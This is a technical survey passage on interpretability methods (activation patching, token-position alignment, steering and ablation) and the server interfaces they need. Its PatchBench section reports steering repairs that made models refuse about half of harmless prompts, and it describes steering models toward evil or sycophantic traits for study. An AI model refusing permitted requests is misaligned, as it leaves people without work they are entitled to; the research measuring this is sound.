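A user who wants to patch any site has to keep the whole source run. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) begins path patching by storing every activation for both prompts. Take a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, the dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B, at two bytes per number. The residual stream then takes up:

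- 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 16 kilobytes, for one token at one layer
- 80 times that, or about 1.3 megabytes, for one token at all layers
- about 1.3 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt

A sweep over 80 layers and 15 positions takes 1,200 patched runs, plus one source run and one unpatched destination run. Sweeps of about this width are normal. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, covers 14 positions across the layers of OLMo-2-13B. These sweeps take a lot of compute because each measurement needs a full forward pass, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes. A server could save nearly half of the computation by starting each patched run at the layer of the edit, since nothing earlier changes. It could also batch many copies of a short prompt and apply a different write to each. All 1,200 copies of a 15-token prompt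 come to 18,000 tokens, no more than a long document.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch instead of running the model separately for each one. It multiplies the difference between the source and destination activations by the gradient, which measures how much the score would respond to a small change at that site. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the whole sweep takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is linear, so it can be wrong for large changes. The method also requires an interface that provides gradients as well as activations. It seems best suited to choosing which sites to test with actual patching.

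The simplest way to supply the stored values is for the user to download them and upload them again. For a sweep of single-vector patches, this requires little data transfer. The source run of a 15-token prompt takes up about 20 megabytes, and the 1,200 uploads add up to the same amount. Path patching requires much more. The outputs of all the heads in a layer together have 8,192 numbers in this model, as many as the residual stream. If a user tests each of the 5,120 heads as a sender and uploads the frozen values every time, the uploads total about 50 gigabytes for a single pair of 15-token prompts.

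The server could instead keep the source run and give the user a handle, a short name to use in later requests ("run 17, layer 10, position 2"). Almost no data then crosses the network. But the server has to store up to 1.3 gigabytes for each 1,000-token prompt, decide when to delete it, and keep other users from reading it. It also has to reject a handle if the model has changed since the run, because the old vectors may not mean the same thing in the new model.

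A third arrangement is to send both prompts in one request, so that the server can discard the activations when it finishes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3.1-8B processes a Colosseum prompt and a Louvre prompt in one batch. At the sixth layer, the code copies the vector at the end of "Colosseum" over the one at the end of "Louvre", and the answer to the Louvre prompt changes from "Paris" to "Rome". (The two names end at different positions, a complication the next section covers.) Both prompts reach each layer at the same time, so the server needs to hold the source vector only briefly. But the user must plan the experiment in advance. Choosing the next patch based on the first results requires running the source prompt again, which takes little compute if the prompt is short.

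Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how much the speed of patching depends on where the edit runs by comparing NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. Petals can't run a user's edits on the server, so it sends the activations at the chosen layer to the user's computer, which changes them and sends them back. NDIF runs the edit next to the model and can return just the logit difference. They installed both systems on the same machine with one graphics card, connected to the user at about 60 megabytes per second, and patched a batch of 32 IOI sentences. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

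The test reflects network traffic more than the two systems' general performance, and a faster connection would narrow the gap. In the 80-layer model, one layer's activations for 32 prompts of 15 tokens take up about 8 megabytes, which takes 0.13 seconds to send in each direction at that speed. Over 1,200 patches, these transfers add more than five minutes.

Each remote request adds a fixed overhead, even when the edit runs on the server. Patching the same kind of batch in Llama-3.1-70B took 2.0 seconds on the researchers' own cluster and 2.4 seconds through NDIF. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it took 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. At 2.4 seconds per patch, the sweep would take about 47 minutes. Seven or eight of those minutes would be overhead, most of which the user could avoid by sending all the patches together.

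### The dispute over dormant pathways

A patch creates a combination of activations that the model may never produce by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the copied value may not fit its new context, and recommends control patches that copy unrelated activations. The problem has caused most argument in subspace patching, where the researcher copies only part of a vector. Let a be the source activation, b the destination activation and v a direction of length one. The patched activation is

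b + (a·v − b·v) v

This gives b the same component along v as a, and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Patching only this component is useful because a model may store a fact like "the first name is the repeated one" along a single direction, in an activation that also holds much other information. Researchers often find v by optimising for the direction whose patch most reliably changes the output in the intended way.

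Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output with the weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is always x and comes from the third value. The first value is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

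Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two values, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source activation is (5, 0, 5), the destination activation is (1, 0, 1), and the formula gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for the source input, even though the patch did not change the third value. The inputs differ in the disconnected value, and the patch moved part of that difference into the dormant one.

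Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They looked for a direction encoding which of the two names comes first, and measured how far a patch along it reduced the model's preference for the right name. Among the neurons of one MLP block, the best direction reduced the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero, which can't affect anything by itself, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching all the neurons in the block strengthened the preference by 8%. A patch along a direction in the residual stream just after the block reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% even after the equivalent removal. (Above 100%, the preference reverses on average.) Patching the residual stream is safer because everything the earlier layers have computed at that position passes through it, so no signal can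 go around the patch.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept most of the calculations but reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees is the real route. After removal, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, keeping only 20% of its effect, so by this test the real route would also be an illusion.

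The 20% loss in that example depends on leaving the trimmed direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length one. Rescaling the trimmed direction to length one removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. The direction becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction gives the same result after trimming and rescaling. The toy network is therefore not evidence for either side about whether the test works.

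The objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a percentage reduction in preference can look large when the original preference was tiny. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

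The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as a part of the model. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate the toy network's coordinates so that the suspicious direction becomes the one the computation actually uses. In a real MLP block, the rotation would have to mix the block's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses it, which they find implausible. It seems reasonable to treat a successful subspace patch inside an MLP block as a hypothesis until it passes further tests. Patching the whole block needs no more access than the original patch, but the removal test requires the block's output matrix, which the developer of a closed model may not want to release.

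### Collateral damage

A patch can also have effects that the chosen metric doesn't cover. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measures such side effects for repairs to a model's safety behaviour. The paper uses "activation patching" more broadly than this section does. The four methods it tests all steer the model towards refusing harmful requests, and none copies activations between prompts. Its results are therefore evidence about the side effects of writes in general.

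The benchmark consists of requests that a particular model should have refused but answered. Canesse and colleagues collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, kept 15,314 of them, and ran each on eight open models. They narrowed the 122,512 responses to 400 clear failures, 50 per model, using an automatic classifier, pairwise ranking by a language model and a manual check.

For each failure, a language model then wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations. Five were harmless requests with the same structure, and five were harmless requests that reused the harmful words. A good repair should make the tested model refuse the original prompt and its harmful variants but still answer the ten harmless prompts. The table gives averages over the four tested models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general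 knowledge.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AST | 90.3% | 51.6% | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | −1.3 |

AST, which pushes towards refusal on every prompt, produced the most refusals of harmful requests but also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless ones. CAST, which uses conditional writes, harmed MMLU scores the least of the four methods, but it did more damage than AlphaSteer or AdaSteer on prompts similar to the failures being repaired. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by 0.07 points and the share of harmless prompts answered by 26.3 points. A general test can miss this damage because few of its questions resemble the requests that the write was meant to block.

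The scores depend on an automatic classifier that recognises refusals and agreed with human judges on 92.6% of 202 sampled answers. Its errors are too few to explain differences of this size. Testing for such damage requires no further access to the model's internals, but the interface must let users apply the same write to many other prompts. Canesse and colleagues tested four methods on 50 failures, with 30 prompts per failure, and so needed 6,000 edited answers for each model.

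## Choosing the token positions to edit

Researchers usually use patching to find which token carries a piece of information at a given layer. This requires an interface that can edit individual tokens. Patching the residual stream at every token turns the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, which doesn't show which token carried the information.

Patching many token positions at once can show that a layer's activations matter, but not which positions matter. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) puts a few trained vectors in front of a logic puzzle to change the model's answer, then tries to undo the change by copying in activations from a run without the vectors. In one group of 24 cases on a Gemma model, copying the activations at all the prompt tokens in one layer removed 79% of the change in score. Copying only those at the last token before the answer removed 1%, and copying only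 those at the syllogism's tokens removed almost nothing.

Adding up effects over positions can also hide them. A connection between two components that scores +50 at one token and −45 at another totals 5 and looks unimportant. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, once with this cancellation and once without it. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% between lists made by the same method from different data.

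### Five ways to name a position

For now, "Colosseum" is again a single token at position 2.

| Address | Example | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute index | Position 2 | The software puts tokens before the text |
| Index from the end | Third from last | The software puts tokens after the text |
| Token identity | Every "Colosseum" token | The word occurs twice, or has a different token elsewhere |
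| Role in the chat template | Last token of the user's message | The user cannot see the template |
| Mask computed from the text | 0, 1, 0, 0 | The server splits the text differently from the user |

Absolute indices are often wrong because many tokenizers put a beginning-of-sequence token before the text. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the library adds this token by default, even for models trained without it, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. "Colosseum" then moves to position 3, and an edit at position 2 changes "The" instead. According to the same notes, this token causes most off-by-one position errors.

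Padding also shifts indices. Software that runs several prompts as a batch often adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If our four-token prompt shares a batch with a six-token one, padding on the left moves "Colosseum" to position 4, though it is still third from last. Padding on the right leaves it at position 2 but makes it fifth from last.

Padding can change the model's output. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, forum user wangkuiyi put four padding tokens before "Hello, my dog is cute" and masked them from attention. GPT-2 had continued the sentence sensibly without the padding, but with it the model repeated "hello". The padding had shifted the position ids, the numbers that represent each word's place in the text. Padding on the left changes a word's index in the padded array but should not change its position id. An interface should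 specify which of the two numbers it takes.

Chat templates add more tokens. They turn a list of messages into one token sequence, with control tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the format can differ even between two models fine-tuned from the same base model. Templates normally include the beginning-of-sequence token, so a user who renders the template and then tokenizes the result with default settings may get that token twice. A bug report on Hugging Face shows a sequence that starts with two copies of token 128000. One reply said the duplicate didn't seem to affect the model's quality much, so someone who looked only at the answers would probably not notice that every later token had moved by one position.

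In the same sequence, five template tokens follow the user's text, so the last token of the user's message is sixth from the end. The last prompt token is a double line break. Many templates add such tokens only if the caller requests the start of an assistant reply, so "last token" can mean two different positions in the same conversation. The number of template tokens also varies between models, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that this can change the best position for extracting a steering vector.

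Naming positions by their role avoids much of this counting. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) counts template tokens before the user's message from the start of the prompt and those after it from the end, using negative indices, so both sets of indices stay valid for a prompt of any length. A position's role also seems to affect how well steering works. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports that, for most datasets, a vector used to change the key-value cache works best at the token with the same role as the one it came from, such as the line break after "assistant", even if the indices differ.

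Identifying positions by role is of little use if the provider hides the template. Researchers can't work out any absolute index without knowing the length of the system prompt, and if the template's ending is hidden, they can't tell whether the last prompt token is the user's final word or a line break. Microsoft notes in its documentation for the agent-training tool Agent-lightning that OpenAI's public API returns token counts and log-probabilities but not token ids. Researchers may be able to tell from a total count that the server added tokens, but not where it added them.

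Many tokenizers have different tokens for "hello", "Hello" and "hello" after a space. Repeated words are a bigger problem when choosing a position. In the IOI sentence, "John" occurs twice. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching with the logit difference detected one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost all the variants they tried detected all three.

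Masks are the most flexible of the five, because they can select any set of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) builds one by comparing two prompts token by token, then patches the positions that differ and those that match in separate runs. But a mask can select the wrong tokens if the tokenization changes. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind the SGLang serving engine, warns that templates trim spaces and rearrange text, so the token ids for a message can depend on when the software renders it and which other messages surround it.

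### Two names of unequal length

The landmark example becomes harder if the two names have different numbers of tokens. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the tokenizer splits "Louvre" into two pieces and "Colosseum" into three:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The | Lou | vre | is | in | |
| Destination | The | Col | os | seum | is | in |
| Source with a filler word | The | old | Lou | vre | is | in |

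Copying position 4 to position 4 would now write the activation for "is" over the one for "seum". The software would raise no error, since both vectors have the same length. The user has to decide which source position corresponds to which destination position, and every way of deciding requires an assumption about the model.

**Patching only the last token of the name** means copying the source vector at position 3 to position 4. This assumes that the last token's vector contains the information about the whole name by the chosen layer. The name's earlier tokens can't contain it, because attention brings information only from the left. In the first layers, the last token may not contain it yet either. The old vectors at "Col" and "os" also stay in place, where later tokens can still use them.

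The evidence for this assumption is mixed. *What's in a Name?* (2026) patched between prompts with real and made-up drug names. In the medical model Meditron3, the largest effect at the last token of the name was 0.176, compared with 0.086 at the token before it and 0.004 at the first. Zhang and Nanda compared the last token of the subject with its middle tokens in GPT-2 XL. When they swapped subjects, the last token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference.

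The copied vector also moves from position 3 to position 4. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start, so the copy still contains some information about position 3. The move matters less in models with rotary encoding, which use position only when an attention head compares queries with keys.

**Padding with neutral words.** With "old" in the source prompt, both names end at position 4 and the user can copy positions 2 to 4 as a block. This assumes that the extra word doesn't affect the answer and that overwriting the activation for "Col" with the one for "old" does no harm. The user can partly test these assumptions by running the padded prompt without a patch. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) adds padding tokens, rather than words, within each segment of the prompt. It warns that this can change the predicted answer, and discards samples whose logit difference exceeds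 5 in absolute value after padding.

**Choosing names of equal token length** is the cleanest option for a single pair, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* leaves out every alteration that changes the token count. The remaining names may not be typical of those left out, because common names tend to split into fewer tokens than rare ones. *What's in a Name?* required equal lengths for both the drug names and the full prompts, as well as a measurable difference between the real and made-up versions, which left 168 sets. Each tokenizer also requires a new list of names. Where no suitable names exist, Zhang and Nanda suggest adding noise to the original name, which keeps the length the same but has the drawbacks described earlier.

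**Averaging over the span.** The user averages the source vectors for "Lou" and "vre" and writes the result at all three pieces of "Colosseum". If the two vectors were (4, 0) and (0, 2), the average would be (2, 1), a vector the model may never produce itself. The method assumes that the information survives averaging and that the pieces of a name are interchangeable. The second assumption seems doubtful if the last piece has a special role.

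Haklay and colleagues combine scores instead of activations. They label spans of text by their meaning, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. They add up the scores within each span for each example, then average over examples. This makes prompts of different lengths comparable. But each score still compares two runs at the same position, so the method doesn't align a pair of runs whose prompts differ in length.

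For long, structured prompts, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches the section headings of the two prompts and maps the positions between headings proportionally. If a section runs from position 10 to 14 in one prompt and from 20 to 28 in the other, position 12 maps to 24. This assumes that corresponding information appears at about the same relative position in both versions of a section.

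For the landmark pair, it makes sense to start with equal-length names, then use the last-token patch to check whether the finding extends to other names.

### What the interface has to return

None of these alignments is possible unless the user knows which tokens the model received. The interface must return three things:

- the token ids the model ran on, including any that the server added
- the full text after the server applied the template, with the system prompt, control tokens and roles
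- a map from stretches of that text to positions, such as "characters 5 to 13 are positions 2 to 4" for "Colosseum"

The chosen positions must stay valid from one request to the next. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that converting token ids to text and back can produce different ids for the same text. vLLM can now return the exact ids of the prompt and the answer if the user sets `return_token_ids`. For patching, the server should also accept ids as input, so that the patched run uses the same tokens as the run in which the user chose the positions.

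A provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret could return only the prompt's length and label its positions "system". The user could then select the right positions in their own text, but couldn't select particular words in the system prompt or align it with another one.

### Where prompts act, and where steering should

Position may seem less important for steering, which aims to change a whole answer, and some tools offer little choice of it. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering framework EasySteer, list one existing tool, repeng, that lets users choose only the layer, and two that let them choose both layer and position. EasySteer also lets users select particular tokens and the stage of processing.

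The choice of positions changes how strong the vector can be. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the largest multiplier for a Llama model was 3 when steering all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens and 80 for the last prompt token alone. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive an approximate exchange rate. To replace a vector of strength λ at many positions with one of strength β at a single position, we set

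β = λ × (total attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to the single position)

If ten positions receive equal attention, a write at only one of them has to be ten times as strong to match the effect of writing at all ten. This scaling matches the output of one attention head, and only if the vector barely changes where the head attends, so it doesn't give the best strength for steering behaviour. Across four models and five tasks, Zhu and Zhu found that steering only the last prompt token often kept much of the control and did less harm to general ability than steering throughout.

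In *Steer Like the LLM* (ICML), Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how much an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations at each token. They gave a model an instruction, for example to be sycophantic, and saved its answer. Then they ran the same answer after the original prompt, without the instruction, and subtracted the activations token by token. The difference, which is what the instruction added, was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It peaked at sentence markers and at points where the answer could have gone on to be sycophantic or not.

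Constant steering adds the same vector αz at every position, so it can't reproduce this pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte's alternative, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), computes a separate strength from each activation a:

f(a) = a + α · max(0, a·w + b) · z

Training sets the direction z, the weights w and the number b. For example, with w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the method adds the vector at strength α to the activation (2, 1) and leaves (1, 2) unchanged. One version of training minimises the squared difference between the edited activations and those under the real instruction, using only answers in which the instruction worked.

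The first test steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. A language model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait. The table gives the average scores when each method was adjusted so that its answers were as coherent as those from prompting. All four steering methods used the squared-difference training.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
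|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength by token helped a lot when steering one layer, but made little difference when steering all layers. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the effect of constant steering to the right tokens in later layers. Compared with no steering, constant steering at one layer moved that layer's activations further from those produced by prompting, but brought the activations a few layers later closer to them.

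PSR did less well against prompting on formatting instructions. A single-layer version trained to make the desired answers more likely followed 55% to 66% of instructions across four models, compared with 11% to 19% for constant steering and 62% to 86% for prompting. Some instructions, such as "include two sections", contain a number that a single direction can't express. On AxBench, which tests 500 concepts per model, all-layer PSR scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting on a 2-billion-parameter model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on a 9-billion-parameter one, out of a maximum of 2. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions, not full system prompts.

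PSR users don't have to list positions, since the formula sets the strength of the edit at each token. But as with a conditional write, the interface has to evaluate the formula during the forward pass.

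## Ablation: replacing an activation with zero, a mean or a value from another input

Researchers use ablation to test whether a model needs the information at a particular site. They remove the information and measure how much worse the model does. If the next layer takes 4,096 numbers as input, they have to substitute 4,096 other numbers for the originals, and every replacement carries some information of its own.

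### Five replacement values

Let a(x) be the activation at the chosen site when the model runs on input x, and let x′ be another input from the same dataset.

| Ablation | New value | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A write |
| Mean | The average of a(x′) over the dataset | A write and a stored average, possibly one per position |
| Resample | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random | A write, activations from other inputs and a new draw for each trial |
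| Gaussian noise | a(x) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution | A write that adds random numbers of a chosen size |
| Optimal | The constant c with the lowest average loss | A write, and gradients to find c |

The noising patches described earlier are resample ablations in which the researcher picks an x′ that differs from x in one respect. Researchers usually add noise to the embeddings, as in the experiments above, rather than to the site under study.

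For a small example, take an activation of two numbers (p, q), and suppose the later layers turn it into the output p + q². The dataset has four inputs:

| Input | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 13 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 5 |
| 3 | (4, −1) | 5 |
| 4 | (4, −3) | 13 |

The mean activation is (4, 0), which none of the inputs produces. The replacements now give different outputs and different errors:

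| Ablation | New value | New output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 97 |
| Mean | (4, 0) | 4 | 41 |
| Resample | Any of the four activations | 5 or 13 | 32 |
| Optimal | (5, 2), for example | 9 | 16 |

Mean and resample ablation keep the value of 4 that all the inputs share, while zero ablation removes it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) generalizes this by splitting an activation into its mean and the input's deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation.

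Resampling input 1 has an even chance of leaving its output at 13, so a single draw could make the site look unimportant. Each trial therefore needs a fresh draw. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew from 15 alternative prompts and still found that the effect varied a lot between draws.

Adding Gaussian noise differs from the other four methods because the new value still depends on the input. For example, adding noise of (1, 1) to the activations for inputs 1 and 4 gives (5, 4) and (5, −2), which are easy to tell apart. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this a partial ablation, as opposed to a total ablation, where the new value is independent of the input.

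Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the model needed. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself, which may resemble another input or contradict what the rest of the network has computed. All total ablations delete the same information, so any extra damage that one does compared with another must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation does the least damage of any total ablation. The average loss from resampling, for instance, is an average over many constants, none of which gives a lower loss than the optimal constant. In our example, at least 81 of the 97 points of error under zero ablation therefore come from spoofing.

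Li and Janson compared ablation methods on the IOI name-completion task in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP block, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. Most of the loss measured with the older methods apparently came from spoofing.

Optimal ablation can understate a component's importance, though. If nine out of ten prompts had the answer "Rome", the constant that minimizes loss might supply "Rome", and a component that normally finds the city would look unimportant. The method seems safest on datasets with varied answers.

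Finding the constant takes more access than using it. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search for each component's constant starts at the dataset mean and takes up to 1,000 gradient steps, with 20 examples per step, so the interface must return the gradient of the loss with respect to the written value. Once the search is done, the user can store the constant and write it like any other.

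### Averages that stay on the server

Suppose a researcher wants the mean of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B over 10,000 texts of 100 tokens each. With 4,096 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, downloading the activations would take:

- about 8 gigabytes for one layer
- about 260 gigabytes for all 32 layers

A server can instead keep a running sum for each layer and a count of the tokens, then divide at the end. The averages take up about 8 kilobytes per layer, or 260 kilobytes in all. If the user can refer to a stored average by name in a write, the averages don't have to leave the server either.

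One average per layer may be too crude. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the original IOI study, computed a separate mean for each token position, so the activation at the second name was replaced with an average over second names. A 15-token template then needs 15 vectors per layer instead of one, which is still very little data. Per-position means work only if all the prompts share a template, because otherwise position 5 might be a name in one prompt and a verb in another.

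The server also has to record which texts went into the mean. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the measured quality of the IOI circuit rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. The original study had used about seven prompts per template.

Resampling can also run entirely on the server. The user submits a set of prompts, and for each trial the server draws one and gets its activation from storage or by running the prompt in the same batch. The server should report which prompts it drew so that others can repeat the experiment.

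### States the model never reaches

The usual objection to zero ablation is that zero is an arbitrary value. If a head's output always has a component of 4 in some direction, later layers can rely on that constant, and they never received inputs without it during training. Mean ablation has a milder form of this problem. It keeps the constant, but the mean may lie in a region where no real activation falls, as (4, 0) did above.

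Redwood Research's post *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input. When researchers say a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that the model doesn't rely on which value goes with which input, though it may rely on the output having its normal range of values. Resampling tests this directly, because the component still produces its usual values but they are no longer linked to the input. The stronger claim that later layers ignore the output would have to be tested by overwriting it with enormous numbers, and almost every component would fail that test.

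But a realistic value can still be misleading. If one head's output in the Colosseum prompt comes from the Louvre prompt, later layers receive evidence for Paris from that head and for Rome from all the others, a combination that no text may produce. The new value also supports a specific wrong answer, whereas a mean over many landmarks supports none in particular. This would explain why resampling did more damage than mean ablation in Li and Janson's test. Resampling seems reasonable for testing whether a component's link to the input matters, and a mean or optimal constant seems better for estimating how much the model loses without the component.

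Experiments with Gaussian noise showed early on that off-distribution edits can give misleading results. Besides the differences from token swaps described earlier, Zhang and Nanda found that noise made head 0.10 in GPT-2 small appear harmful, although it normally helps with IOI by detecting that a name has occurred before. They suspect that noise broke this head, which is in the first layer and receives the noisy embeddings directly.

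Noise also has to be the right size. One experiment used noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly smaller.

Li and Janson removed the subject of a factual prompt in GPT-2 XL, using either noise or a trained constant, then restored the outputs of a window of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. The best window recovered 42.6% of the probability of the right answer with the constant and 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably do little for this task, recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore showed more clearly which layers mattered.

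Unnatural activations can be harmless. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds them across a wide range of intervention methods, and distinguishes harmless cases from "pernicious" ones, in which the edit can mislead researchers about how the network normally works. The two are difficult to tell apart in real models because nobody knows the true mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore gives a model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's own prompts, which provides a ground truth for scoring detectors of misleading edits.

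A server that keeps averages could also warn users about unusual values. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score answers, stores the mean and covariance of each component's activations. It measures how far a patched value lies from the mean, relative to the normal spread in each direction, and flags distances above 2. If a flagged patch also has a sizeable effect on the output, the library labels it "pernicious". Unless the library rescales the distance, this threshold would flag ordinary activations too. For normally distributed activations, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so it would be about 64 for 4,096 numbers. The covariance also takes far more storage than the mean, about 34 megabytes per site at this size.

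### How circuit scores depend on the ablation

A circuit is a set of components thought to perform a task. To test one, researchers often ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's logit difference remains. In the original indirect object identification (IOI) study, 87% remained under mean ablation.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method:

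- Resampling instead of using the mean lowered the score.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those outside the circuit, also lowered it.
- Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised it. When they also respected the circuit's token positions, the median was well over 100%.

Even the order of averaging and dividing mattered. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 10 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 5 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the full model's gives 7/11, or 64%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt (50% and 200%) gives 125%.

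Miller and colleagues then used a tiny transformer that software had compiled from a known program, so that its true mechanism was not in doubt. At each token, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the network supplies only the token's position. Resampling from another input leaves this unchanged, since position 3 is position 3 in every input, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position, so the connection seems essential. Earlier researchers had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, and three automatic search methods based on resampling failed to match it. Judged against the resampling circuit, all three were perfect. (Miller and colleagues had also adjusted two of the methods to work on individual connections.)

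The right circuit depends on the question. One suggestion for IOI is to use zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that selects which name.

Whether an experiment ablates whole components or individual connections can matter more than the replacement value. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only those the search had selected, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The stricter test, which keeps only the selected connections, requires an interface that can ablate individual connections.

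Several recent papers have repeated their experiments with a second type of ablation, with mixed results, though the findings held in the two papers described here. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating a set of heads made it return to ordinary addition, with 100% accuracy, whether the replacement was zero, a mean from 100 ordinary sums or a value matched to each problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation across six tasks and five models.

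In other cases the choice of replacement value mattered. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) calls zero ablation the harsher method and reports more variable circuit scores with it. In a pilot on a small reasoning model for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper therefore uses zero ablation, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads' complete output. Large effects seem to hold up better than close rankings when the method changes, so close comparisons are worth repeating with a second replacement value.

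### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing uses resample ablation to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher states which parts of the network matter and what each computes. They then replace every activation with one that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and check whether the model still performs as well.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second, and part D is true if either check succeeds. Part C and the third number don't matter. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the explanation allows us to swap A's activations because the first number is greater than 3 in both. We can't swap B's, because 6 passes the check and 0 fails it. We can swap D's, because D is true for both inputs. C's activations can come from any input.

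The full procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input.
2. For each important part that feeds into the current one, draw a new input that agrees with the current input on that part's supposed value.
3. For the unimportant values that feed into the current part, draw any input at random.
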